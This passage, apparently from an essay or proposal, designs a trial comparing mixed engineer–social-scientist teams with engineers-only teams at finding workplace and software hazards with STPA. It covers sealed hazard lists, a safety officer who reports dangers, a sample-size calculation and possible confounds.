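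The limit of 20 matters because the developers of STPA say that it finds more possible causes of accidents than older methods do, and a longer list isn't always better. Sealing the lists avoids the weakness of the Google trial that Mylius cites, which relied on hindsight to estimate prevented incidents. The investigators would have to both read software records and visit workplaces, because doing only one would make it easier to confirm one discipline's hazards than the other's.

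Nobody should keep a serious danger secret for the sake of an experiment. An independent safety officer would read the lists at the start and warn the operator of any hazard that might kill or badly injure somebody. The operator might then prevent the hazard, so the investigators would immediately check whether the conditions for it were already present.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose the number of confirmed hazards typically varies between teams by about three (the standard deviation), and the researchers want to detect an average difference of two. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams of each kind is

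n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35.3

The 36 teams of each kind in this design would be just enough. They would require 288 people for two weeks, or about 11 years of one person's work, plus the year of investigation. The assumed figures are guesses, and a pilot with a few teams would give better estimates.

Even if the mixed teams clearly do better, the result could have two explanations. Social scientists may know something that engineers do not, or any team may do better when its members have different backgrounds. The researchers could separate these explanations by adding teams that pair machine-learning engineers with engineers from aviation or medical devices. They should also report hazards by type, because a team with only two engineers may find more staffing problems and miss more software faults.

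At the end of the year, the researchers could give all the lists to the operators and return six months later to see which confirmed hazards they had fixed. This would show whether operators were slower to hire another nurse than to install a software update.
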